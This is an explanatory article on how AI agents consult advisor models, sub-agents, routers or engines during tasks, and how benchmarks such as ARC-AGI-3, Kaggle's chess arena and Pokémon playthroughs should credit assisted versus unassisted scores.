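# AI agents that consult other models, and how to evaluate a single agent

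## How an agent asks another model for help during a task

AI agents can consult other AI models during a task, and some do so routinely. An agent is a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. By itself, the model only takes in text and images and produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, supplies its observations, memory and tools and carries out the actions it chooses. A tool might be a web search, a command line or a second model.

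In a consultation, an agent working on a task asks another model, or another instance of the same model, to give advice or solve part of the problem. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and history. The executor is the model that carries out the task and takes the actions. An advisor gives the executor guidance when consulted but takes no actions itself. A sub-agent is a separate model instance that an agent gives part of the task to.

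The vocabulary matters because test results are usually reported under a single model's name. A result is an unassisted score if the executor had no access to any other model, and an assisted score if it could consult one or more named models. An assisted score is a result for the executor and those models together.

### One call to the advisor tool

Anthropic built consultation into its API on April 9, 2026, by adding an advisor tool. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) recommends the tool mainly as a way to save money. A cheaper model, Sonnet or Haiku, works through the whole task and consults the more capable and more expensive Opus only on decisions it cannot reasonably settle alone. Anthropic reports better benchmark scores for such pairs than for the cheaper model alone.

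The developer lists the advisor among the executor's tools and names the model that will fill the role. The executor then decides when to call it, as with any other tool. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, the call is always empty. It signals only that the executor wants advice now, and anything the executor tries to put in it never reaches the advisor. Anthropic's server starts a separate run of the advisor model, under instructions that Anthropic wrote, and gives it the executor's full transcript, including the developer's instructions, the list of tools, the earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The executor can therefore ask a specific question by writing it in its running text before it calls. Anthropic suggests doing this when the advice conflicts with something the executor has found.

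The advisor has no tools, so it cannot look anything up or test its suggestions. It works from the transcript and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and passes on only the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Including reasoning, the advisor usually generates 1,400 to 1,800 tokens per call, but in Anthropic's tests on hard reasoning problems the average was between about 4,200 and 5,900 when developers set no limit.

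The executor then resumes with the advice in its context. In Anthropic's worked example, a developer asks for a program that shares jobs among several workers and shuts down cleanly. The executor says it will consult the advisor, then does so. The advisor suggests a design and warns that finishing the jobs still under way at shutdown is the tricky part, and the executor writes the program broadly as advised. The executor is not forced to follow the advice. Anthropic's suggested instructions tell it to take the advice seriously but adapt if a recommended step fails or a file contradicts a specific claim.

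The whole exchange normally happens inside one request, and Anthropic bills each model's tokens at that model's rate. The usage record returned with the answer lists each run separately, but its headline totals cover only the executor, so a results table that used those totals would omit the advisor's tokens. When the newest Opus model is the advisor, the developer receives the advice in encrypted form, and only Anthropic's server can decrypt it for the executor. An evaluator can then count and price the calls but can't read the advice.

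The April announcement paired Opus with the two smaller models, and Anthropic now permits more pairs. An advisor is usually more capable than its executor, but it only needs to be equally capable. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, which covers the version in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lists Opus advising Opus and Sonnet advising Sonnet among the accepted pairs. Haiku 4.5 can call an advisor but cannot serve as one.

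Calls are unlimited by default, but developers can cap the number per turn. A turn is everything the executor does before it hands back to the user, and it can span several requests. Once the executor reaches the limit, further calls return an error and it continues without advice. To limit calls across a whole conversation, a developer has to count them and remove the tool when the limit is reached. Claude Code has no setting that caps or forces calls; users can only ask for more or fewer of them in their instructions. If Anthropic's server rejects a pairing that Claude Code had accepted, Claude Code resends the request without the advisor and shows no error, so a run that a tester believes is assisted may contain no advice.

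The executor's freedom to decide when to call depends on its instructions. The tool's built-in description encourages a call near the start of a complex task and again when the executor hits difficulty. Anthropic also offers optional instructions that require a call before the executor first edits a file. Researchers have begun to treat timing as a separate problem. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies how an agentic system can learn when to consult a stronger model.

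### Advisors, sub-agents, routers and engines

A single model's name can refer to any of four arrangements, one of which is an executor model that consults a stronger advisor. The executor keeps control and takes every action, while the advisor guides its decisions through a short text. The executor still has to be good enough to carry out the plan.

A sub-agent takes over a piece of the work and hands back a result. In the common pattern, as Anthropic describes it, a large model splits up a job and delegates the pieces to smaller ones. The advisor tool reverses this and leaves the smaller model in charge. A sub-agent can also be a second instance of the executor's own model, with the same training and knowledge. It adds a specialised instruction, a context focused on one problem, and extra computation. People can reasonably disagree about whether this counts as outside help. It may be acceptable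 to someone measuring what a model can do with a generous budget, but not to someone measuring how it copes in one continuous run.

A router chooses which model acts, and the chosen model produces the answer itself, without advice from the others. Users can route requests by hand, and Claude Code has a setting in which Opus plans and Sonnet then takes over. Software can also route requests automatically. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when the classifiers flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to attempts to copy Fable's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

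This caused trouble for independent testers, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56 percent when every refusal counted as a failure. Neither figure measures how much science Fable 5 knows, since the first includes another model's answers and the second mostly measures the safeguards. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 percent for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 percent for those in which Opus 4.8 took over. That gap is also hard to interpret, because the classifiers had picked out tasks on particular subjects, which may have been harder. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to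 find out which model had done what.

In the fourth arrangement, a language model uses a chess engine, an ordinary program rather than a second language model. The engine searches through possible continuations and returns a strong move. With access to one, a language model could beat opponents far above its own level while doing little more than passing along the position and playing the move it gets back. Using an engine is not a consultation as defined above, but it raises the same difficulty about credit even more clearly, because a finished move leaves the executor much less to do than a plan in words does.

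An evaluator can set the terms for any kind of help from another model in three ways. The evaluator can build the help in, so that the harness calls a second model on a fixed schedule whether or not the executor needs it. The evaluator can also offer help as a tool and leave the decision to the agent, so the score partly reflects how well the executor judges when to ask. Or the rules can forbid help, although an agent with internet access might still find a way to reach another model. Undeclared help is any use of another model that the rules forbid or the report does not mention.

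### Gemini Plays Pokémon

A well-known early case combined scheduled and optional help in one harness. Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical role-playing games for the Game Boy, a handheld console. The player explores towns, caves and mazes, trains a team of creatures for battles, solves puzzles and finally defeats a series of champions. In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic started a live stream of Claude playing Red. On March 28, Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, started one of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Blue.

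Zhang's own account, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describes a loop in which the harness took a screenshot, laid a grid over it, added facts from the game's memory such as the player's position, and sent all of this to Gemini. Gemini then either replied with its next move or called one of two sub-agents, each another instance of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a specialised prompt.

The pathfinder sub-agent planned routes, typically through long mazes and across floors covered with tiles that send the player spinning off in a fixed direction. Its prompt told it to simulate a path-finding algorithm in its reasoning. Zhang gives the example of breadth-first search, which examines every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Pathfinder simulated the algorithm in text, without running any code. According to the description reproduced in *A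 Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the prompt also told it to check the resulting path against the map information it had. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) adds that pathfinder often had to reason over more than 100,000 tokens and found paths of up to 50 actions, in extreme cases 150.

The other sub-agent, the boulder puzzle strategist, handled puzzles late in the game in which the player has to push boulders into place without blocking the way, much as in the warehouse puzzle Sokoban. Zhang notes that Gemini could occasionally solve these puzzles without the sub-agent, but succeeded more reliably with it. The sub-agent was a second instance of Gemini that could concentrate on one problem, and it had no knowledge that the first instance lacked.

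Gemini itself chose when to call either sub-agent. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* took this as a sign that the model could at least tell routine situations from complex ones. This inference is plausible but weakly supported. Showing that Gemini called the sub-agents at the right moments would require comparing its choices with runs in which the calls came at other times or not at all.

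Zhang's harness also included a helper that the main model did not control. Every 25 turns, another instance, Guidance Gemini, reviewed the last 100 actions, criticised them and suggested what to do next. Its suggestions came from what Gemini had learned about the game in training and were often wrong or incomplete. Zhang considered supplying a real walkthrough but decided that would be unfair.

Other substantial parts of the harness involved no second model. Zhang's software kept a map that filled in as Gemini explored, and Gemini received it as text. A summary replaced older messages roughly every 100 actions. The data from the game's memory was probably the most important part, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble reading the raw pixels of the screen. Zhang removed the images during one stretch, and the model did about as well as before. Gemini was largely playing from the harness's written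 description. Removing the images tested the setup but did not measure what the sub-agents contributed.

Gemini finished the game on May 2, 2025, after 813 hours. Zhang altered the harness during the run, mostly with general improvements, though once Zhang told the model that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. A second run began on May 22 with a harness that stayed the same throughout, and took 406.5 hours, half as long. The improved harness may not explain the whole difference, because the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a prompt that told the model to act like a complete newcomer to the game, which plausibly reduced its false beliefs. Luck may also have played a part, since there was only one run with each setup.

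Claude had not finished Red by then, and spectators compared the two models. Zhang asked them not to, saying "Please don't consider this a benchmark". The models received different information and had different tools. Claude had an automatic navigation tool that Gemini lacked, and Gemini had its map, its pathfinder and its scheduled critic. qingze's *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* quotes an earlier description of Claude's harness that mentions a knowledge base and a "critic Claude" to help maintain it. Spectators were therefore comparing two systems, each with more than one model instance, rather than two individual models.

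A fair comparison would have required running both models several times in the same harness. In December 2025, *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* reported no known full playthroughs of that kind. They took too long and cost too much, and each of the main developers had free access to only one company's models. The available step counts made a less precise comparison than they appeared to. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game, in 9,454 steps, while Gemini's first run through Blue took 106,505, but the game, the harness and the model all differed. Steps are also an inconsistent unit, since a harness that allows more button presses per step will produce a lower count.

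### Pokémon in 2026

These runs are out of date, because models now need much less support. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Red in May 2026. By then, according to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Claude's harness no longer had a critic. It had gained a tool for zooming in on the screen and another for storing screenshots, neither of which involves a second model. About two months earlier, Gemini had beaten Blue without the map, the pathfinder or the boulder strategist, although it could still write programs to find its own way. That is weak evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have managed without them a year before. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone.

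Some testers now measure speed, since finishing the game no longer distinguishes the best models. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 earned the first badge in Pokémon Blue after 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol after 283,474 and Grok 4.6 after 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames. The Game Boy runs at roughly 60 frames a second, so the fastest model took about 45 minutes of game time and the human took about 11.

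Some systems that play Pokémon Red still get help from a second model. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, September 2026) reports that Jev, which is not a language model and picks from a list of options, finished the game in under a week while Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. On the project's own page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen writes that Jev knew where to go next only because it had a guide. This line also advertises Mathiesen's company, which sells an assistant that guides people through software. Downing's headline credits Jev with the win, but the result leaves open whether the ability belongs to the model that acted, the model that advised it, or the whole system.

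## The case for testing the model without help

Testing the model without its helper is one way to settle who deserves the credit for a win like Jev's. People who favour this want a test of general ability to show what a model can do with a problem nobody prepared it for. Outside help spoils such a test because a weak model can score well by relying on a stronger one. Help can also come from engineers who do the hard thinking beforehand and write it into the harness, and the score then partly measures their work.

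Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of 25 puzzle games. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 out of 100 on the same games by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Gemini read the manuals rather than questioning GPT-5.6, so this is not quite consultation, but it raises the same problem of how much credit each model should get for the score. Someone who saw only Gemini's name and score would conclude that it can work out unfamiliar games. Its score without the manuals would show how far that is true.

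Supporters of unassisted testing can still accept expert help during training, because the model keeps what it learned. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), an untrained Qwen model solved between 13 and 26 of 100 puzzles without expert guidance and between 22 and 33 with guidance during play. After training on the expert's guidance, it solved between 47 and 52, and that gain does not depend on having the expert available.

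### The launch rule of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, applied this view when it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The benchmark has 135 turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player starts without knowing the goal or the rules, and has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and kept only games that at least two of ten members of the public could finish on first sight. They published 25 games and kept the rest private.

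The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a good human first-time player completes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 earns 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions; reasoning and tool calls do not. The rules about help are especially important because an agent could consult an advisor before every move without losing points, although the leaderboard does show what each run cost in dollars.

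At launch, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The prompt asked for an exact action, and the model's whole reply carried over to the next turn. The foundation supplied no tools and allowed no custom harness, though software still passed the grids and replies back and forth. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the private games the foundation uses to test commercial models, at 0.50 percent.

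The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains the rule mainly as a defence against two kinds of overfitting, meaning preparation that raises the score without raising general ability. First, someone who knows the public games can train a model on them or write a harness for them. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human solutions, which takes no intelligence. Second, a developer can prepare for this type of game in general, by training on similar games or building suitable strategies into the harness. Even choosing the right tools by hand can raise the score, and the foundation did not want to measure the skill of the person who chose them.

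ARC-AGI-3 tests a model under the conditions faced by a person who walks into the testing centre with no briefing and no tools. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, argued in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that if ordinary people can solve the games that way, a general AI should not need special prompts and handholding. This is partly a decision about what "general" should mean, which experiments cannot settle. Testing without help also matters in practice, because a comparison with people is fair only under similar conditions. When ARC Prize later let GPT-6 Astra write and run code during the games, Astra built its own maze solvers and planners. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

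The foundation also predicted that future systems would not need custom harnesses, and that prediction has held up well. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.17 percent on the private test games, in a minimal harness that lets a model carry its own notes forward.

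ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the private set used for commercial models, which weakens another of the foundation's reasons. The foundation had refused to rank systems by their scores on the public games partly because it considered those games easier than the private ones.

Testing with a bare prompt also doesn't rule out preparation during training. In an earlier test on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in what the model had learned. An unassisted score may therefore still partly reflect human effort aimed at the test.

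### The Duke harness on two games

The foundation's main experimental argument comes from a test of harnesses. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tried the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model run Python code to search and analyse its past actions. No second model took part, so the experiment tested a change of setup, not consultation.

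On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without the harness and 97.1 percent with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent both ways. The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and use the controls well enough to play almost as efficiently as a person, so its zero without the harness did not mean that it could not see or reason about the game. This counts against the view that the unassisted score shows what a model can do.

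The foundation drew a different lesson, that harness gains on games the designers have seen do not carry over to games they have not. The Decoder's article likewise described the result as a success on a known game and a failure on an unfamiliar one. But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers worked with, so the harness did carry over to one new game, TR87, though not to BP35. These two results are good evidence that transfer is uneven, but they do not show that it fails in general.

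Two games also can't show how well the harness usually works, especially when the foundation chose them to illustrate an extreme split. The same four Duke researchers report a score of 50.2 percent over the public games on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists self-reported results. In a follow-up, *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design with Opus 4.6 and averaged 42.4 percent over all 25 games. Luck also affects the scores. With GPT-5.5, their design averaged 41.2 percent per run, but 60.1 percent when they took the best of five runs on each game.

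Their results for individual games suggest why the gains are so uneven. In a maze game where the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent in all five runs with a searchable log of the game and averaged 34.2 percent without it. The log added little in games where the current grid shows most of what the player needs to know. A harness that supplies memory helps when a lack of memory is the obstacle, and Opus 4.6 probably faced a different obstacle in BP35. Opus 4.6 also had uneven results in a differently designed harness from the company Symbolica, whose *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists 69.21 percent on TR87 and 0.22 percent on BP35. Stronger models in later harnesses have scored 100 percent on every public game, including BP35.

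A larger experiment better supports the foundation's worry. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revise them twice after seeing results from five games. They scored every version on twenty other games as well. Initial scores were similar, at 26.13 points on the five games and 24.54 on the other twenty. Over 27 independent attempts, the revisions added an average of 8.42 points on the five games and 2.80 on the other twenty, about a third as much, and the smaller gain is uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain at all.

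The engineers in that study were models, so it does not directly measure how well human designs transfer, but Lehmann and Vahdati share the foundation's concern about human designs. They write that when a person redesigns the harness for each new task, what improves is "the engineer's understanding, transferred into the system by hand". They compare their results with Tycho, a harness that people helped to develop. With Claude Opus 5 at the same setting, Tycho scored 100 on every public game, while the harnesses that Opus 5 built for itself averaged 39.95 on twenty of them. Human guidance may explain much of this difference, but Tycho also kept a fuller record of each game and made far more calls to the model.

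### Chess without an engine

Kaggle, Google's data-science site, applies a similar rule to ordinary games. It opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament for eight language models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Kaggle to host AI chess tournament to evaluate leading AI models'* (2025), the rules barred all third-party tools, including Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The models played from text and received no list of legal moves. They had up to 60 minutes for each move. A model that tried an illegal move got three retries and forfeited the game if they all failed.

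Chess ratings illustrate the reason for the ban. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, or about 91 percent for a lead of 400 points and 99.7 percent for a lead of 1,000. Suppose two language models are 1,000 points apart when they play unaided, and both then get access to Stockfish and follow its moves. Stockfish is now in effect playing itself, so the expected score is close to even. Any remaining difference mostly reflects mistakes in copying moves.

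Both models would also receive a rating near Stockfish's own, which had passed 3,700 according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said that such engines would without a doubt beat every leading language model of the time. Engine ratings come from a different pool of players, so they are not directly comparable with language models' ratings, but the gap was clearly very large. Overruling the engine would almost always have made a model's play worse.

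The ban also follows from what Google wants to measure. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes the chess benchmark as a test of strategic reasoning. Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second, while a language model relies more on recognising patterns. An engine would replace the reasoning that the benchmark is meant to test. This argument is weaker for an advisor that gives only general advice in words.

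However, Kaggle's rules withhold more than strategic help. They do not provide a list of legal moves, so a model has to keep track of the board and can lose a game because of a tracking error. Someone interested only in strategy could reasonably supply the list. Testing a model without help therefore measures several abilities at once, and an evaluator still has to decide which difficulties the test should include.

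### Where the model ends

All these rules depend on the evaluator being able to tell the model from its helpers. That is hard when the evaluator reaches the model through a provider's interface and sees only inputs and outputs. The foundation concedes in *ARC-AGI-3* that a model may be using its own tools behind the interface. There can also be two models behind one name, as was disclosed for Claude Fable 5, which had Opus 4.8 answering some of its requests. A provider could also run several instances on each request, have them check one another's work and return a single answer. An outside developer who set up the same instances would be using a custom harness and would break the launch rule.

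The line between a model and outside help also moves over time, because providers can build a method that once counted as help into the model itself. Prompting a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique, and OpenAI later built such reasoning into its model o1. The foundation expects the best ideas from harness research to end up behind the providers' interfaces too.

The problem is harder to resolve when an agent consults copies of the same model. Symbolica's harness uses one instance of Opus 4.6 to direct four kinds of sub-agent, also Opus 4.6, which explore, theorise, test and solve. Symbolica reports 36.08 percent on the public games, against 0.25 percent for Opus 4.6 without the harness. The copies may not explain this gain. Fox and colleagues put Symbolica's result at 39.0 percent under the current scoring, slightly below the 42.4 percent they got from Opus 4.6 with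 a log and no sub-agents. There were too few runs to read much into that difference, but Fox and colleagues' result suggests that a single instance can make a gain of this size. A rule that allowed only one instance would forbid Symbolica's harness and allow the Duke design, although both rely on the same model's knowledge and on human engineering.

The best reply is to ask who prepared the system for the test rather than how many instances it uses. ARC Prize set out to rank systems that providers offer through a general-purpose interface and that nobody specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. Several copies therefore count as part of the test-taker if the provider runs them for every customer, but as help if someone arranged them to play these games. ARC Prize tries to enforce this by generally requiring that a commercial interface bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a provider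 with so many customers has to build for general use. The requirement makes special preparation less attractive but can't exclude it. Another drawback is that the score now applies to a commercial service, which may contain more than one model.

ARC Prize's testing policy covers the help that an evaluator can control. Tools, including code execution, are off by default, and testers must declare any they turn on in the test's published settings. Web search stays off because it could leak the private games. The policy can't show what a provider runs on its own servers, which outsiders have few ways to check. Published costs give some indication, since a provider that runs many copies will usually charge for them. But ARC Prize uses retail prices, which may not reflect the provider's own expenses.

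Even a provider's openly documented features can be contentious. OpenAI disputed the official setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and ARC Prize now separately reports results obtained with providers' own context features. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but found this tolerable if the settings and the cost are clear.

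Stockfish and GPT-5.6's manuals for Gemini are still clear cases, but an advisor that is a copy of the executor is doubtful. If the provider includes the copy in every request, the foundation's definition treats it as part of the test-taker, but if an evaluator adds it, it is a tool that has to be declared. The same computation can therefore produce an unassisted score in the first case and an assisted score in the second. A defender of unassisted testing has to accept this, on the ground that nobody added the copy with the test in mind in the first case.

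## The case for testing the whole system

A test of the whole system covers everything that runs: the model, its instructions, memory and tools, and any other models it can consult. The tester therefore doesn't have to decide whether a copy of the model counts as help. People mostly use agents with these things attached, so a score without them may be a poor guide to how useful or dangerous an agent will be. Supporters add that nobody can test a model without a harness. Even the simplest harness determines how much of the past the model sees, how the screen is shown to it and what happens to its replies, and each of these choices can change the score. So an unassisted score also measures a system, often one that nobody would choose to use.

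Companies that build agent software argue forcefully for testing the whole system. NVIDIA, announcing its agent system AVO, calls a frontier language model "only one component of an AI agent" and reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 inside AVO, up from a 30 percent baseline. That baseline matches ARC Prize's official result for Opus 5 on the private games, but outside developers normally have only the public games to test on, so the two figures probably come from different games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* is more relevant to ordinary use, because Strands says it used the same minimal harness that developers already run in their products. Both companies are promoting their own software, but their scores are in line with others on the public games.

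### GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings changed

OpenAI made the best-documented case on July 29, 2026, when it published an analysis of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Sol's official score was 7.8 percent, up from 0.4 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI found the low score puzzling because Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, and had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots.

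ARC Prize had already looked into GPT-5.5's failures. According to its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote out a strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the model's recorded reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. This method can locate where a model's reasoning went wrong, but it is less suited to telling whether the model or the harness was at fault, because that requires running the same model in a different harness.

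After reading some of Sol's attempts, OpenAI noticed two features of the official harness and ran Sol in a different one. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a 64 by 64 grid takes up 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most 42 grids. The shortest winning run that Symbolica shows for its own system took 118 actions, so the start of a game could easily be dropped before a player finished it.

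OpenAI then turned on two settings of its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the history. The second, compaction, summarises a history that has grown too long, whereas the official harness cuts off the beginning. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. It also measured the 175,000 limit in tokens instead of characters, but this made little difference because almost all the text was grids, which OpenAI's software splits into about one token per character.

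On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3 percent with the official harness and 38.3 percent with the two settings, which also cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI attributes much of this reduction to shorter deliberation before each move, since Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. With the settings, Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. It still scored below people, whose average OpenAI estimates at 48 percent from the official game logs.

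The task sets are easy to mix up. The official score of 7.8 percent is for the private games, while 13.3 and 38.3 percent are for the public ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts 7.8 beside 38.3, which makes the improvement look almost fivefold, when it was just under threefold on the public games. The headline comparison with Opus 5 has the same problem, because Opus 5's 30.2 percent is also an official score. There is also no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other. ARC Prize expects systems to do better on the private games, but Sol did worse on them with the official harness.

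OpenAI introduced the two settings one after the other but published a score only for both combined, so we can't tell from its results which mattered more. OpenAI also had an interest in a higher score. But ARC Prize has since found a large effect of the same kind on its private games, where GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent with OpenAI's context features.

The case also weakens one of the main arguments for a single standard harness, that it treats every model alike. ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by saying that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But The Decoder, which reports this response, also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, the common harness put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

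In OpenAI's experiment, Sol got back its own reasoning and a summary of its own history, and no second model was involved. The experiment is therefore good evidence for testing a model the way people use it, but it does not show that advice from another model should count towards the score.

### General settings and custom harnesses

In his response to OpenAI, François Chollet ruled out any harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer of the interface can use them. The two settings that OpenAI changed meet both conditions.

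Supporters of whole-system testing have their own reason to accept something like this distinction. A score predicts how useful an agent will be only if the agent has the same help when people use it. Retained reasoning is available for any task, but the manuals GPT-5.6 wrote for Gemini 3.7 Flash cover only 25 games. Gemini's score with them is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a new game without a manual.

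Taken literally, Chollet's conditions would also allow some consultation. Anthropic's advisor tool would meet them with its standard instructions, because it was not made for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can switch it on. It would no longer meet them if it were given special instructions about grid games. But Chollet was talking about ways of managing a model's context, and neither of the harnesses that ARC Prize now describes for its official tests includes an advisor. His conditions therefore don't show that the foundation has accepted consultation.

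### Symbolica and Poetiq

Symbolica's system calls further instances of a model during play. Agentica, the company's software kit, lets an agent write and run Python code, keep objects in memory between steps and start other agents. Symbolica reports that its ARC-AGI-3 entry from March 2026, a team of Claude Opus 4.6 instances, finished 7 of the 25 public games and 113 of 182 levels, for an unverified score of 36 percent. The entry cost $1,005 to run. The model alone cost $8,900 at a higher reasoning setting and scored close to zero. A user choosing between the two would hardly care that the better and cheaper one contained several instances.

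It is less clear whether the result tells that user anything about other tasks. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion, lairv relayed Symbolica's position that the harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts. A former developer of Agentica answered that the kit is general but that any application needs its own tools and instructions for using them. The developer said the aim had been to give the agent an efficient way to play without telling it any solutions. These two positions are compatible because Symbolica built a specific harness with a general kit. The harness is still off limits by Chollet's standard, and the 36 percent result is mainly evidence about these games.

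The company had used the same kit a month earlier on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids and has to produce the output for a new input. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a Python program to turn inputs into outputs, runs it on the examples and revises it when the results don't match. The agent can start sub-agents at any point, up to nine per attempt, and pass each one only the material it needs. Sub-agents might explore competing theories in parallel, or check whether a rule that fits the examples also works for the new input. They are instances of the same model as the first agent, which decides whether to use them at all.

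Poetiq, another company, built a system for the same puzzles in which the software controls more of the process. According to Symbolica, it makes several independent attempts at a puzzle at once, revises each program using its errors on the examples, then ranks the candidates and selects from them. ARC Prize verified a version that used Gemini 3 Pro. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 31 to 54 percent while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31, about 38 times as much. Poetiq itself reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, at around $60 per puzzle.

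Poetiq's system fits the definition of a consultation less well than Symbolica's, because its software calls the model repeatedly according to a fixed scheme and no agent asks for help partway through. Neither system involves a stronger advisor, so the two results support counting extra computation and organisation around one model. Someone could accept both scores and still object to a score that a weak executor earned by consulting a much better model.

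Poetiq conceded that its solver was specialised. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the company told a critic that the broader system it had used to produce the solver was meant for general use. The solver also worked with GPT-5.2 without adjustments for that model. This shows that the design carries over to other models, but a prospective user would need evidence that it carries over to other tasks.

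Chollet and colleagues write that all the harnesses of this type they had seen were specific to one domain. Even so, in late 2025 ARC Prize added a leaderboard category called Model Refinements for systems built on top of commercial models, and it verified Poetiq's system there. Its current rules for outside submissions allow calls to external models if anyone can buy access to them. ARC Prize then runs the system on private tasks and accepts the score only if it is within 3 percentage points of the public score for ARC-AGI-2, or within 15 for ARC-AGI-3. This partly addresses the worry about overfitting, because a system that only replayed known solutions would fail on tasks its makers had never seen.

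### Estimating what a model makes possible

The argument for testing the whole system is stronger when the purpose is to estimate danger. To learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, a developer needs to know what that person could do with the model and every other tool available to them. If a test leaves out a tool that attackers will have, a low score gives false reassurance.

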